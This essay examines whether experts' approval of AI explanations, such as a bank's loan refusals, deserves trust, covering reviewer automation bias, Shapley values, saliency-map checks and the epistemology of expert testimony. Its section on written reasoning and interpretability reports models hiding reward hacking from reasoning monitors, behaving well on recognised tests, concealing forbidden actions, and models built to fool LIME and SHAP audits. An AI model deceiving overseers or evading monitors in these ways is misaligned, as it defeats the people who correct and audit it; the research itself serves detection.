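The claim about lay people is much weaker, because the students' preference for faithful explanations of X-rays was small and not statistically significant. Only the doctors showed a significant preference of this kind, when they judged models that told male butterflies from female ones, a subject they had not been taught. The researchers had taught the students to tell the butterflies apart, and the students then behaved much as the doctors did with X-rays. Knowing the subject, even from a short lesson, therefore seems to be enough to cause the bias. The result also doesn't mean that lay people are better judges in practice, because a loan applicant isn't given a score for how faithful an explanation is.

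### AI experts and their own tools

AI experts ought to be better at asking whether an explanation describes the model. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some used SHAP, a popular tool that calculates Shapley attributions. Others used a model simple enough to plot the effect of each input as a separate curve.

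The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the model predict unusually high incomes at exactly 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. Only one noticed another, that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One wrote of the jump at 38: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

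Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but considered it just as ready for use. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately say what the scores on any of the charts meant. Several had trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

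In a later and more damaging experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) gave 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar model. A control group had ordinary programming tools, and the other four groups each had a different interpretability tool.

| Tools | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming tools | 19.7 minutes | 59.2% |
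| Simple model with charts | 3.9 minutes | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42.4% |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 3.3 minutes | 40.9% |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 4.6 minutes | 41.7% |

Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The practitioners with interpretability tools did barely better than that. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to stop looking once they have a good enough answer, which a clear chart provides quickly. The control group had to read documentation and write code, and learned more about the model as they did so.

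The questions were a somewhat unfair test of the charts, since each included a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen because it looked right on a chart. But wrong answers also look right on real charts, and AI experts are supposed to notice. Experience made practitioners only slightly less likely to choose the answer that looked right, and no less likely to settle for a plausible one. In the 2020 survey, by contrast, people with more experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

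Some knowledge of AI can even make a meaningless explanation more attractive. Ehsan and colleagues showed 96 students taking an AI course and 83 people with no AI background videos of three robots. The robots made identical moves to fetch supplies across a dangerous landscape. One gave reasons for its moves in plain English, one only announced them ("I will move right"), and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. These were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, and they can't show why the program rated one move above another.

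Both groups liked the robot that gave reasons, and both read too much into the numbers. People without an AI background took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them. The AI students found the numbers harder to understand than the plain announcements but rated that robot as more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to diagnose faults, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. The AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher than the other group did. The AI students were undergraduates giving impressions, so the result may not hold for working engineers, but it resembles the data scientists' faith in charts they couldn't describe.

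### Why expertise helps and why it misleads

Experts seem hardest to mislead when they have already reached their own view, as the dermatology study's lead author suggested. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. But those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so confidence seems to protect experts only if they had it before they saw the advice.

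A prior view can also mislead, because experts tend to treat agreement as proof. In Kaur and colleagues' first study, one data scientist checked the suspicious pattern in age by running a statistical test on the data. The result matched the SHAP chart, so the data scientist concluded that all was well. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so it was bound to give the same result. A credit officer could easily make a similar mistake. If the bank has long refused people who move house often, the model will have learned this from the bank's records and the officer from its habits. Their agreement about an applicant would then not be independent evidence that the decision is right.

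Time pressure makes experts rely on the AI more. When Rosbach and colleagues limited the time for half of the images, the pathologists gave the AI's number more weight. They didn't abandon correct estimates more often, but when they did, their new estimates were further from the truth. Someone who reviews a long queue of files at a bank or hospital probably works under more pressure than these pathologists did, and for longer.

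The last problem is approval by routine, when a reviewer approves decisions without really examining them. Suppose the bank's model is right about 98 of every 100 refusals. An officer who approves every refusal unread will be right 98% of the time. A careful colleague who catches half of the bad refusals, but also wrongly overturns 5% of the good ones, will be right only about 94% of the time and will take far longer. A bank that judged its reviewers by speed and overall accuracy would therefore reward the officer who didn't read the cases. As the model improves, this incentive gets stronger and reviewers get less practice at finding mistakes. Wrong advice was common in the experiments. Jabbour and colleagues' participants saw the biased model in half of their AI-assisted cases, so they had more chances to become suspicious than most reviewers get at work.

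Asking reviewers whether they thought for themselves doesn't reliably show whether they did. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs for a series of patients, sometimes with an AI's suggestion and sometimes with an explanation as well. The suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and adding explanations did not increase that influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions.

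### What an expert's approval is worth

An expert's approval is evidence that a decision is sound only if the expert would probably have objected to an unsound one. To judge how strong that evidence is, the applicant would need to know how often this expert approves good decisions and how often they approve bad ones. Even a well-qualified expert who approves nearly everything gives the applicant almost no information.

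Researchers rarely measure how often experts accept wrong predictions. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 41 assessed whether clinicians understood the explanations and 36 whether they trusted the AI. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two of these found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In both studies where explanations helped, the designers had tried to prevent blind acceptance, one by deliberately making the decision less smooth and the other by showing contrasting explanations, as in a court case. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. Even if they had also accepted every correct prediction, their agreement would have been weak evidence that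 a prediction was right.

Most of these studies are also small. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias. Some trials include no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, which it lists as a limitation. Its title is accurate, but the radiologists' results show how much a trial can miss by testing only correct advice.

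The missing figure isn't technically difficult to measure. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often a correct answer became wrong and how often the reverse happened. Researchers can also introduce faults deliberately. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), they randomly shuffled the reasons given for an insulin dose without telling the clinicians.

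A bank rarely learns which of its refusals were mistakes, so to test how well a loan officer catches errors, it would have to plant some. It could add files with known errors, such as a mistyped income or another customer's payment history, to the officer's queue and count how many the officer approves. Without a figure like that, the applicant has only the expert's word. When Kaur and colleagues asked data scientists how they would convince a customer that the model was the right one to use, some answered that they would ask the customer to trust their judgement.

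## Can anyone tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

Even if the bank's expert is honest, has plenty of time and reads every chart correctly, the expert can still mislead the applicant if the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model did. Tests can expose many unfaithful explanations, but no test can yet certify that an explanation of a large network is faithful, because nobody has a list of the network's true reasons to compare it with. Even a correct explanation can leave out what the applicant most needs to know, as a case with only two features shows.

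### Two loan rules with identical scores

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the 1950s to divide a team's winnings among its members. In machine learning, the features are the team and the model's output is the winnings. Engineers add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much the output changes when a particular feature arrives. The average of those changes is the feature's Shapley value. For a feature i out of n features:

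Shapley value of i = sum, over all groups S without i, of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the model's output when it has only the features in group S, and |S| is the number of features in that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose two loan models look only at income and savings. The "and" model approves applicants if both are high, and the "or" model approves them if at least one is. An approval counts as 1, a refusal as 0, and a missing feature as low.

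| What is high | "And" model | "Or" model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 0 | 1 |
| Savings only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Both models approve an applicant who has high income and high savings. Two features can be added in only two orders, and a feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes across them. Under the "and" model, adding income first changes nothing (0 to 0), but adding it after savings produces an approval (0 to 1), so its value is (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Under the "or" model, adding income first produces an approval and adding it second changes nothing, so its value is (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Savings also scores 0.5 under both models.

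If this applicant lost her job, the "and" model would refuse her, but the "or" model would still approve her. An expert who had only the scores couldn't tell her which decision to expect.

A simpler method removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls. It gives income and savings 1 each under the "and" model and 0 each under the "or" model, which does reveal the difference. But the zeros misleadingly suggest that neither feature mattered, although the model would refuse an applicant who had neither. Shapley values avoid this because they always add up to the whole difference between the applicant's result and the starting point, which is 1 here, whereas the removal scores add up to 2 under the "and" model and 0 under the "or" model.

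The woman the bank refused has the same problem in reverse. If her income and savings are both low, and the bank compares her with someone who has plenty of both, each feature scores −0.5 under either model. Under the "or" model she would only have to raise one of them to get the loan, but under the "and" model she would have to raise both. The bank could truthfully tell her that the two counted equally against her, and she still wouldn't know whether to raise one or both.

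The scores also depend on what "missing" means. Engineers often fill in a missing feature with values from other applicants instead of treating it as low. Suppose half of all applicants have high income and, independently, half have high savings. The "and" model then approves 25% of applicants and the "or" model 75%. In both models, the two features equally split the gap between the successful applicant's result and the average approval rate, so each feature scores 0.375 under the "and" model and 0.125 under the "or" model. The scores differ only because the approval rates differ. An "or" model would also give her 0.375 for each feature if applicants were poorer and only a quarter of them passed.

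In real data, income and savings tend to rise together, so filling them in separately creates applicants who hardly exist, such as top earners with no savings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a checklist for publishing such scores and recommends that researchers acknowledge the correlation between features and the ambiguity in how they define v.

### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

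None of those scores was wrong by its own definition. Some heat maps have a more basic fault, which is that they barely depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two ways to find out. ("Saliency map" is another name for a heat map.)

In one test, the researchers took a network that could recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a faithful heat map should have changed completely. In the other test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its heat maps with those of a properly trained network. In their example, if diagnoses were randomly assigned to CT scans and the heat maps stayed the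 same, the maps could not have explained anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

Two of the methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and GradCAM, which highlights broader regions. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisper maps than the plain gradient, failed, as did a version of GradCAM that incorporates it. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any trained model.

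Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. When they compared the new map with the original numerically, taking account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, they found almost no relation, but nobody would have noticed this by looking. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that many methods produced sensible-looking explanations for a network that could only guess.

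Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a method might fail the check because of the images chosen. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so an untrained network may well respond to it, and a correct map for a trained network would highlight it too. Similar maps for the two networks therefore need not mean that the method is flawed. To test this, they built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that came from a particular group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one. Guided Backpropagation had failed the original check but passed this one, as did the plain gradient.

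This shows that Guided Backpropagation's heat maps can depend on the model, but it doesn't help someone who has a single heat map of an ordinary photograph and wants to know whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map which doesn't depend on the model is useless for finding faults in it. They conclude more broadly that the check may be too weak to rank methods, because good and mediocre ones can both pass. Under the 2026 checklist, researchers should still report at least one of the two checks, but also a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability (how much the explanation changes when the input barely does).

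Experts also want explanations to reveal faults that nobody suspected. In one famous success, which Fleisher (2022) recounts in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. But snow is easy to see and is obviously the wrong thing to rely on.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this more systematically in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They planted irrelevant signals in training images and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. They then tried feature attributions, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the most influential training images. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed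 to a planted signal in models that didn't use it. A credit officer who already suspects that the model relies on postcodes can test for that directly, but an explanation may not alert anyone who doesn't suspect it.

### Measuring faithfulness without an answer key

A common way to measure faithfulness is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's confidence falls. If those features drove the output, confidence should fall quickly.

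*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) applied a test of this kind to two real methods and to heat maps made of random numbers. When the top 30% of pixels were removed, the drop in confidence was above 0.9 for all three, so even the random maps got a high score. This is probably because a picture missing almost a third of its pixels is unrecognisable, whichever pixels they are.

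*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, notes that results also depend on how large the deleted patches are, what replaces them, and whether the researchers track the model's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one. Deleting the applicant's income from a loan file raises the same difficulty, because an engineer has to put something in its place. Entering zero would create a file unlike almost any the model was trained on, and a jump in the risk score might reflect the file's strangeness more than the importance of income.

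*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) tested the measures used to judge whether explanations are faithful. Nobody knows the true explanation of a network's output, but a network is a perfect explanation of itself, and an explanation gets worse as researchers randomise it. A sound measure should therefore give the network a perfect score and give an explanation lower scores the more it is randomised. Of the measures compared, only the one the paper proposed passed, and by that measure the leading concept-based methods were not faithful. The test and the new measure come from the same paper, which is a reason for caution, but the test is so easy that failing it is a serious flaw in the other measures.

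### When methods disagree

No single measure is reliable, and running several explanation methods may not help an expert, because the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and most had seen methods contradict each other in their daily work. The researchers then compared six popular methods on four datasets, one of them about credit. They checked whether pairs of methods picked the same top features, ranked them in the same order and agreed on whether each counted for or against the result. The methods often disagreed, and data scientists who saw conflicting explanations tended to fall back on rules of thumb, such as choosing the method they knew best.

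More careful testing wouldn't remove all of this disagreement. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that explanations are almost never unique, and that methods that look like technical variants can rest on different ideas of what an explanation is. The plain gradient describes a mathematical property of the model. Integrated gradients explain an input only by comparing it with a reference input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a related method, defines an explanation as a set of contributions that add up to the output, and its inventors defended it mainly by showing that the pictures it produced looked right.

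Shapley values and removal scores can both be right even when they differ, as they did for the two loan models. An expert who finds two methods in conflict therefore has to work out whether either is wrong, and a bank that would prefer not to mention a factor can pick the method that gives it less weight. Methods that agree can still share an error if they fill in missing features in the same unrealistic way, and when a heat map matches the output of an edge detector, something is probably wrong.

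### A single explanation from a distance

The applicant has much less evidence than the expert, since she sees only one explanation and can't examine the model. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare people in her position to a nightclub customer whom the bouncer turns away for a discriminatory reason while blaming the dress code. They showed that a single explanation from a remote service can never expose such a lie.

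Suppose the bank secretly refuses everyone over 60, including a woman of 63 who earns 38,000. It then looks for a respectable rule that would also have refused her, such as "income below 40,000", and puts that in the letter. She can confirm that her income is below 40,000 and that the rule leads to a refusal. The bank can find a rule like this for any case, so no one can prove from a single letter that it is lying.

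Comparing two letters might reveal a false explanation. If a man of 35 with the same income gets a loan, the rule in her rejection letter can't be the one the bank uses. But applicants rarely compare letters, and the bank can make contradictions rarer by inventing narrower rules, such as "income below 40,000 and less than three years at the current address". Le Merrer and Trédan found that in practical settings, even someone who collected several explanations would be unlikely to catch the lie.

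A dishonest bank can also fool an expert who can send files to the model but can't inspect its workings. LIME alters the applicant's file in many small ways and records the model's answer to each version. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that detected these artificial files and applied a harmless rule to them, while discriminating against real people. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues proved in *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (2024) that if a company's model is flexible enough to fit any data, an auditor estimating a property such as equal approval rates can do no better than choose test cases at random. This is one reason auditors ask for access to the model itself.

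### Written reasoning

Language models can generate their reasoning in plain English, but that reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by planting an influence and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. In another kind of test, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need those steps to reach it.

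A bank could run the first test on its own system by submitting the same loan file twice, once with a note that the branch manager dislikes the applicant. If the recommendation changed from approval to refusal but the model's reasoning cited only income, that reasoning would be unfaithful. Mentioning the note wouldn't prove the reasoning faithful, because the model might still leave out other influences that nobody thought to plant.

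Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 are old models now, and there are signs that the problem is growing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A supervisor learns most from written steps when the model can't solve the problem without them, and as models do more of the work internally, they need to write less of it down.

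Some models can also adjust what they write in their reasoning. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The ability makes it easier for a model to hide things, but it doesn't show that the model does so.

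Training itself can make reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted by Cheng, gives an example. Models in training often learn to take shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, and developers penalise this. Google analysed a small training run that had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

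A supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which supports the idea that the pressure was responsible. The affected run was not part of any released model, and at the end its reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts.

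Removing that pressure may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments on openly available models trained with a KL penalty, a standard way to keep a model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps the penalty kept the wording of their reasoning close to that of the original model, which hadn't learned to cheat, while the rewards changed what the models did.

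### Looking inside the network

If the text leaves things out, researchers can examine the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in English. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether such a description is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation means. So the researchers trained a second copy to reconstruct the activation from the description. They gave the description a higher score the closer the reconstruction was to the original activation.

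This is a clever substitute for an answer key, but a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every statement in the passage is true. A passage could include a false detail alongside the true ones that carry the information. The two copies could also come to use a word in a sense that a human reader would misunderstand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, so they checked their findings with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, for instance, the passages suggested that the model sometimes took a conversation to be a test without mentioning this in its output.

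Another tool, the Jacobian lens, picks out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. To name the currency of the country where Kyoto is, a model might first need to identify "Japan", even if its answer never includes that word. If the lens shows "Japan", it could still be picking up a mere association. Researchers test this by changing the model's internal activity. For example, they could replace the activity for "Japan" with that for "India" and see whether the answer changes from yen to rupees. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises Anthropic's result as showing that such concepts causally mediate multi-step reasoning.

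The readings still need cleaning up. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that discards noisy data, filters out spurious words, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps a model used. They ask readers to treat this result as preliminary.

An intervention can also overturn the result of an ordinary test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass. When Lindsey's team subtracted a pattern of activity that corresponded to this recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Subtracting a pattern can disturb other things in the network too, so the 8% is not a precise measure of how the model behaves outside tests, but it gave good reason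 not to believe the 0%.

Successes like this have changed what researchers aim for. Anthropic's team used to concentrate on working towards a complete account of how networks work by breaking them down into understandable parts. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and written reasoning was becoming a less dependable guide. Investigators also urgently needed to know why Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Tools that translate activations into text were improving faster, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda and colleagues, had made a similar change a year earlier.

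Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more optimistic about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Neurons in an older image model seemed to respond to unrelated things, most famously cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames that model's design and weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, he finds that 99% to 100% of the neurons in the model's last layer are easy to interpret. He calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to isn't enough to explain a decision, which depends on how very many neurons combine.

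For now, a bank that rents a language model over the internet usually can't see the model's activations, so the bank's expert would have to rely on what the developer reports about them.

### Simplified explanations and simple models

Some critics think post-hoc explanations are inherently misleading. The simple model that LIME fits works nothing like the network and sometimes gives a different answer, so the critics call the result a rationalisation. Fleisher replies that science is full of useful simplifications. Students who learn Newton's mechanics come to understand why objects fall, although the theory is strictly speaking false. In Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that describes the relevant patterns of cause and effect, and can use that information. Understanding also comes in degrees, so an applicant can partly understand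 a decision without knowing what an engineer knows.

This is a good answer to the claim that no simplified explanation can convey understanding, but it leaves open whether a particular one does. Physicists have tested Newton's theory against measurements and know where it is inaccurate, but the applicant doesn't know in which cases the simplified version matches the bank's model. Fleisher's standard also rules out some explanations that are technically correct. For example, a refused applicant can't use two scores of −0.5 to work out whether she must raise her income, her savings or both.

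Fleisher is stricter, requiring a bank to give true reasons to someone it has refused. If the bank cites low income when something else drove the decision, it has failed to respect that person's right to an explanation. So the bank may simplify its real reason but not replace it with a more presentable one.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can interpret directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a complex model can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while getting its reasons wrong. Journalists at ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending,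 and concluded that its scores depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that the scores may depend on age in a way that their simpler analysis couldn't capture.

She proposes using models that people can read directly instead. For predicting rearrest, she cites a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences that was about as accurate as COMPAS. Complex models often have little or no advantage on data like this, where each column already means something. Loan files are similar, so the case for readable models is strong in lending. It is weaker for images and translation, where Fleisher notes that many developers see a clear advantage for deep networks.

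People can misread even readable models. Machine learning practitioners did barely better than guessing when Kaur and colleagues tested them on one. Mattioli and colleagues add that even an interpretable model, if it is accurate, is usually too complicated for anyone to grasp a complete explanation of it.

With a rule as short as "income and savings must both be high", however, the refused applicant could see that raising only one would not be enough. If the bank published the rule in advance, it also couldn't choose a convenient reason after each refusal. Any applicant could apply the rule to her own file, and a single refusal that didn't follow from it would show that the bank was deciding some other way.

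## Why does an expert's endorsement leave the question of trust open?

The applicant can't check a neural network's decision herself, as she could with a short published rule, so she has to fall back on the expert who reviewed the refusal. This only helps if she has some reason to believe the expert, and her search for one can turn into a regress:

1. She can't assess the bank's model, so she relies on an expert to assess it for her.
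2. She can't assess the expert's reasons either, so she needs grounds for trusting the expert.
3. Those grounds, such as a qualification or a colleague's recommendation, come from other people, whom she also can't assess.
4. She therefore needs grounds for trusting those people, and the same problem comes up again.

The ancient Greek sceptics argued that a series of reasons like this must continue forever, circle back to a reason already in it, or stop somewhere.

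The bank could hire a second reviewer to check the first, and a regulator could inspect both. But the number of experts and the money to pay them are limited, so the checking has to stop somewhere. The applicant gains little from the extra checks because she still has to take the last expert on trust.

Expert endorsement can be circular. For example, an expert may hold a certificate from a professional body whose examiners all hold the same certificate. Two incompetent experts might vouch for each other just as two competent ones would, so their mutual praise doesn't help a member of the public tell whether they are competent.

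If the series stops, it may stop at someone she trusts for no reason, which leaves her with no protection against whoever sounds most confident. Or it may stop at something she can judge for herself, such as a record of predictions that came true or a proof that a simple program can check. Stopping there would answer the argument, because step 3 assumes that her grounds must always be somebody's word.

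### Blind trust and trust by default

The problem is much older than AI. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman traces it to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 and 1991 that lay people who rely on an expert necessarily do so blindly.

Hardwig thought people could gain knowledge this way, so he was not a sceptic. If the bank's expert is honest and competent, an applicant who takes the expert's word may well know that the refusal was sound. But Goldman points out that calling her trust "blind" seems to imply that she has no rational justification for her belief, which is also a kind of scepticism. If the expert had never opened the file, she would have received the same letter and had the same reasons for believing it.

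It matters how blind the trust is. In his 1991 paper, Hardwig first calls it "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman notes, drops the qualifier. An applicant whose trust is only partly blind can't follow the expert's reasoning, but she can find out whether the expert exists, has the stated qualification and works for the bank. These facts don't settle whether the refusal was sound, but they should affect how confident she is that it was.

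Tyler Burge (1993) and Richard Foley (1994) avoided the regress by denying that she needs such grounds. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, people may believe a claim they understand when someone presents it as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Burge doesn't base this on how often speakers have been right. Foley thinks that other people's opinions have "fundamental authority", meaning that we can reasonably let them influence us without particular evidence that those people are reliable. He distinguishes this from derivative authority, which depends on reasons to think that a speaker is well placed to know.

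Goldman suspects that Burge and Foley took this position partly because the alternative looked hopeless. Most of what anyone knows came from other people, and nobody has personally checked enough of it to conclude that people are generally reliable. Goldman isn't sure the alternative is hopeless. Young children mostly hear people talk about things in plain view, such as a toy under the piano, and they can see that the speaker is looking at it. That might be enough evidence that people usually know what they are talking about. He doesn't insist on this, and it wouldn't help the applicant much, because she can't watch the expert look at the model.

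It is sensible to trust a stranger's directions to the station by default, but new information can easily undermine that trust. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. He would have reason to believe the descriptions until he opened his eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold. The applicant would be in much the same position if she learned that the expert had never had access to the model.

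The default doesn't help when experts disagree. Suppose an expert from a consumer group calls the same refusal unsound. Under the Acceptance Principle, the applicant may provisionally believe either expert, but she can't believe both, and the principle gives her no reason to prefer one. To choose, she has to find out more about the two experts or about what other people think. Foley also holds that people who disagree with someone have more initial reason to trust themselves, but this doesn't help an applicant who has no opinion about credit models. She could avoid the conflict by never asking a second expert, but then her confidence in the first would depend on not having checked whether others disagree.

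Experts find it easier to judge one another. Goldman cites Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists do this, a process Kitcher calls calibration. They compare a colleague's opinions with their own, and if they can't judge someone directly, they ask colleagues they have already calibrated. A credit officer could read 20 of a colleague's decisions, see how many looked right, and weigh that colleague's opinion of a third officer accordingly. This chain of checks ends with the officer's own knowledge of lending. The applicant has no such knowledge, so the regress is a much bigger problem for her.

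Goldman looks for evidence a layperson could use to judge an expert, much as a juror judges a witness. A juror who didn't see the crime can still find out whether the witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

### How much an approval is worth

The applicant can be more or less confident, whereas the discussion so far has covered only whether she has grounds for trust. A short calculation shows how much the expert's approval should change her confidence.

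Suppose 90% of the bank's refusals are sound, and the expert approves 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. Out of 1,000 refusals, the expert approves 855 of the 900 sound ones and 40 of the 100 unsound ones. The expert's approval therefore raises the probability that her refusal was sound from 90% to 855 out of 895, or about 95.5%.

Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that this expert approves everything without reading it. The probability that the expert approves a sound refusal becomes 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.965, and for an unsound one it becomes 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58. By Bayes' theorem:

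probability that an approved refusal is sound = (0.90 × 0.965) ÷ (0.90 × 0.965 + 0.10 × 0.58) ≈ 0.937

| Chance that the expert approves everything | Probability that an approved refusal is sound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.955 |
| 30% | 0.937 |
| 60% | 0.921 |
| 100% | 0.900 |

Someone who doubts an expert still gets some evidence from the expert's approval, though less than if she trusted the expert. The approval is worthless to her only if she is certain that the expert approves everything, and even then she is no worse off than before she heard it.

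This makes the regress less alarming. Suppose somebody vouches for the expert, and this person would describe 90% of careful experts as careful, but also 50% of those who approve everything. Her suspicion that the expert approves everything should then fall from 30% to about 19%, which raises her confidence in the refusal from 0.937 to 0.944. Her confidence could never exceed 0.955, however many people joined the chain, because even a careful expert approves 40% of unsound refusals. A stricter expert would help her more. If the expert approved only 10% of unsound refusals when reading them properly, her confidence would reach 0.959 even with her original suspicion.

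An objection from the expert would be much stronger evidence than an approval. A careful expert objects to 45 of the 900 sound refusals and 60 of the 100 unsound ones, so a refusal that draws an objection is probably unsound (57%). The suspicion that the expert approves everything doesn't weaken this evidence, because such an expert would never object.

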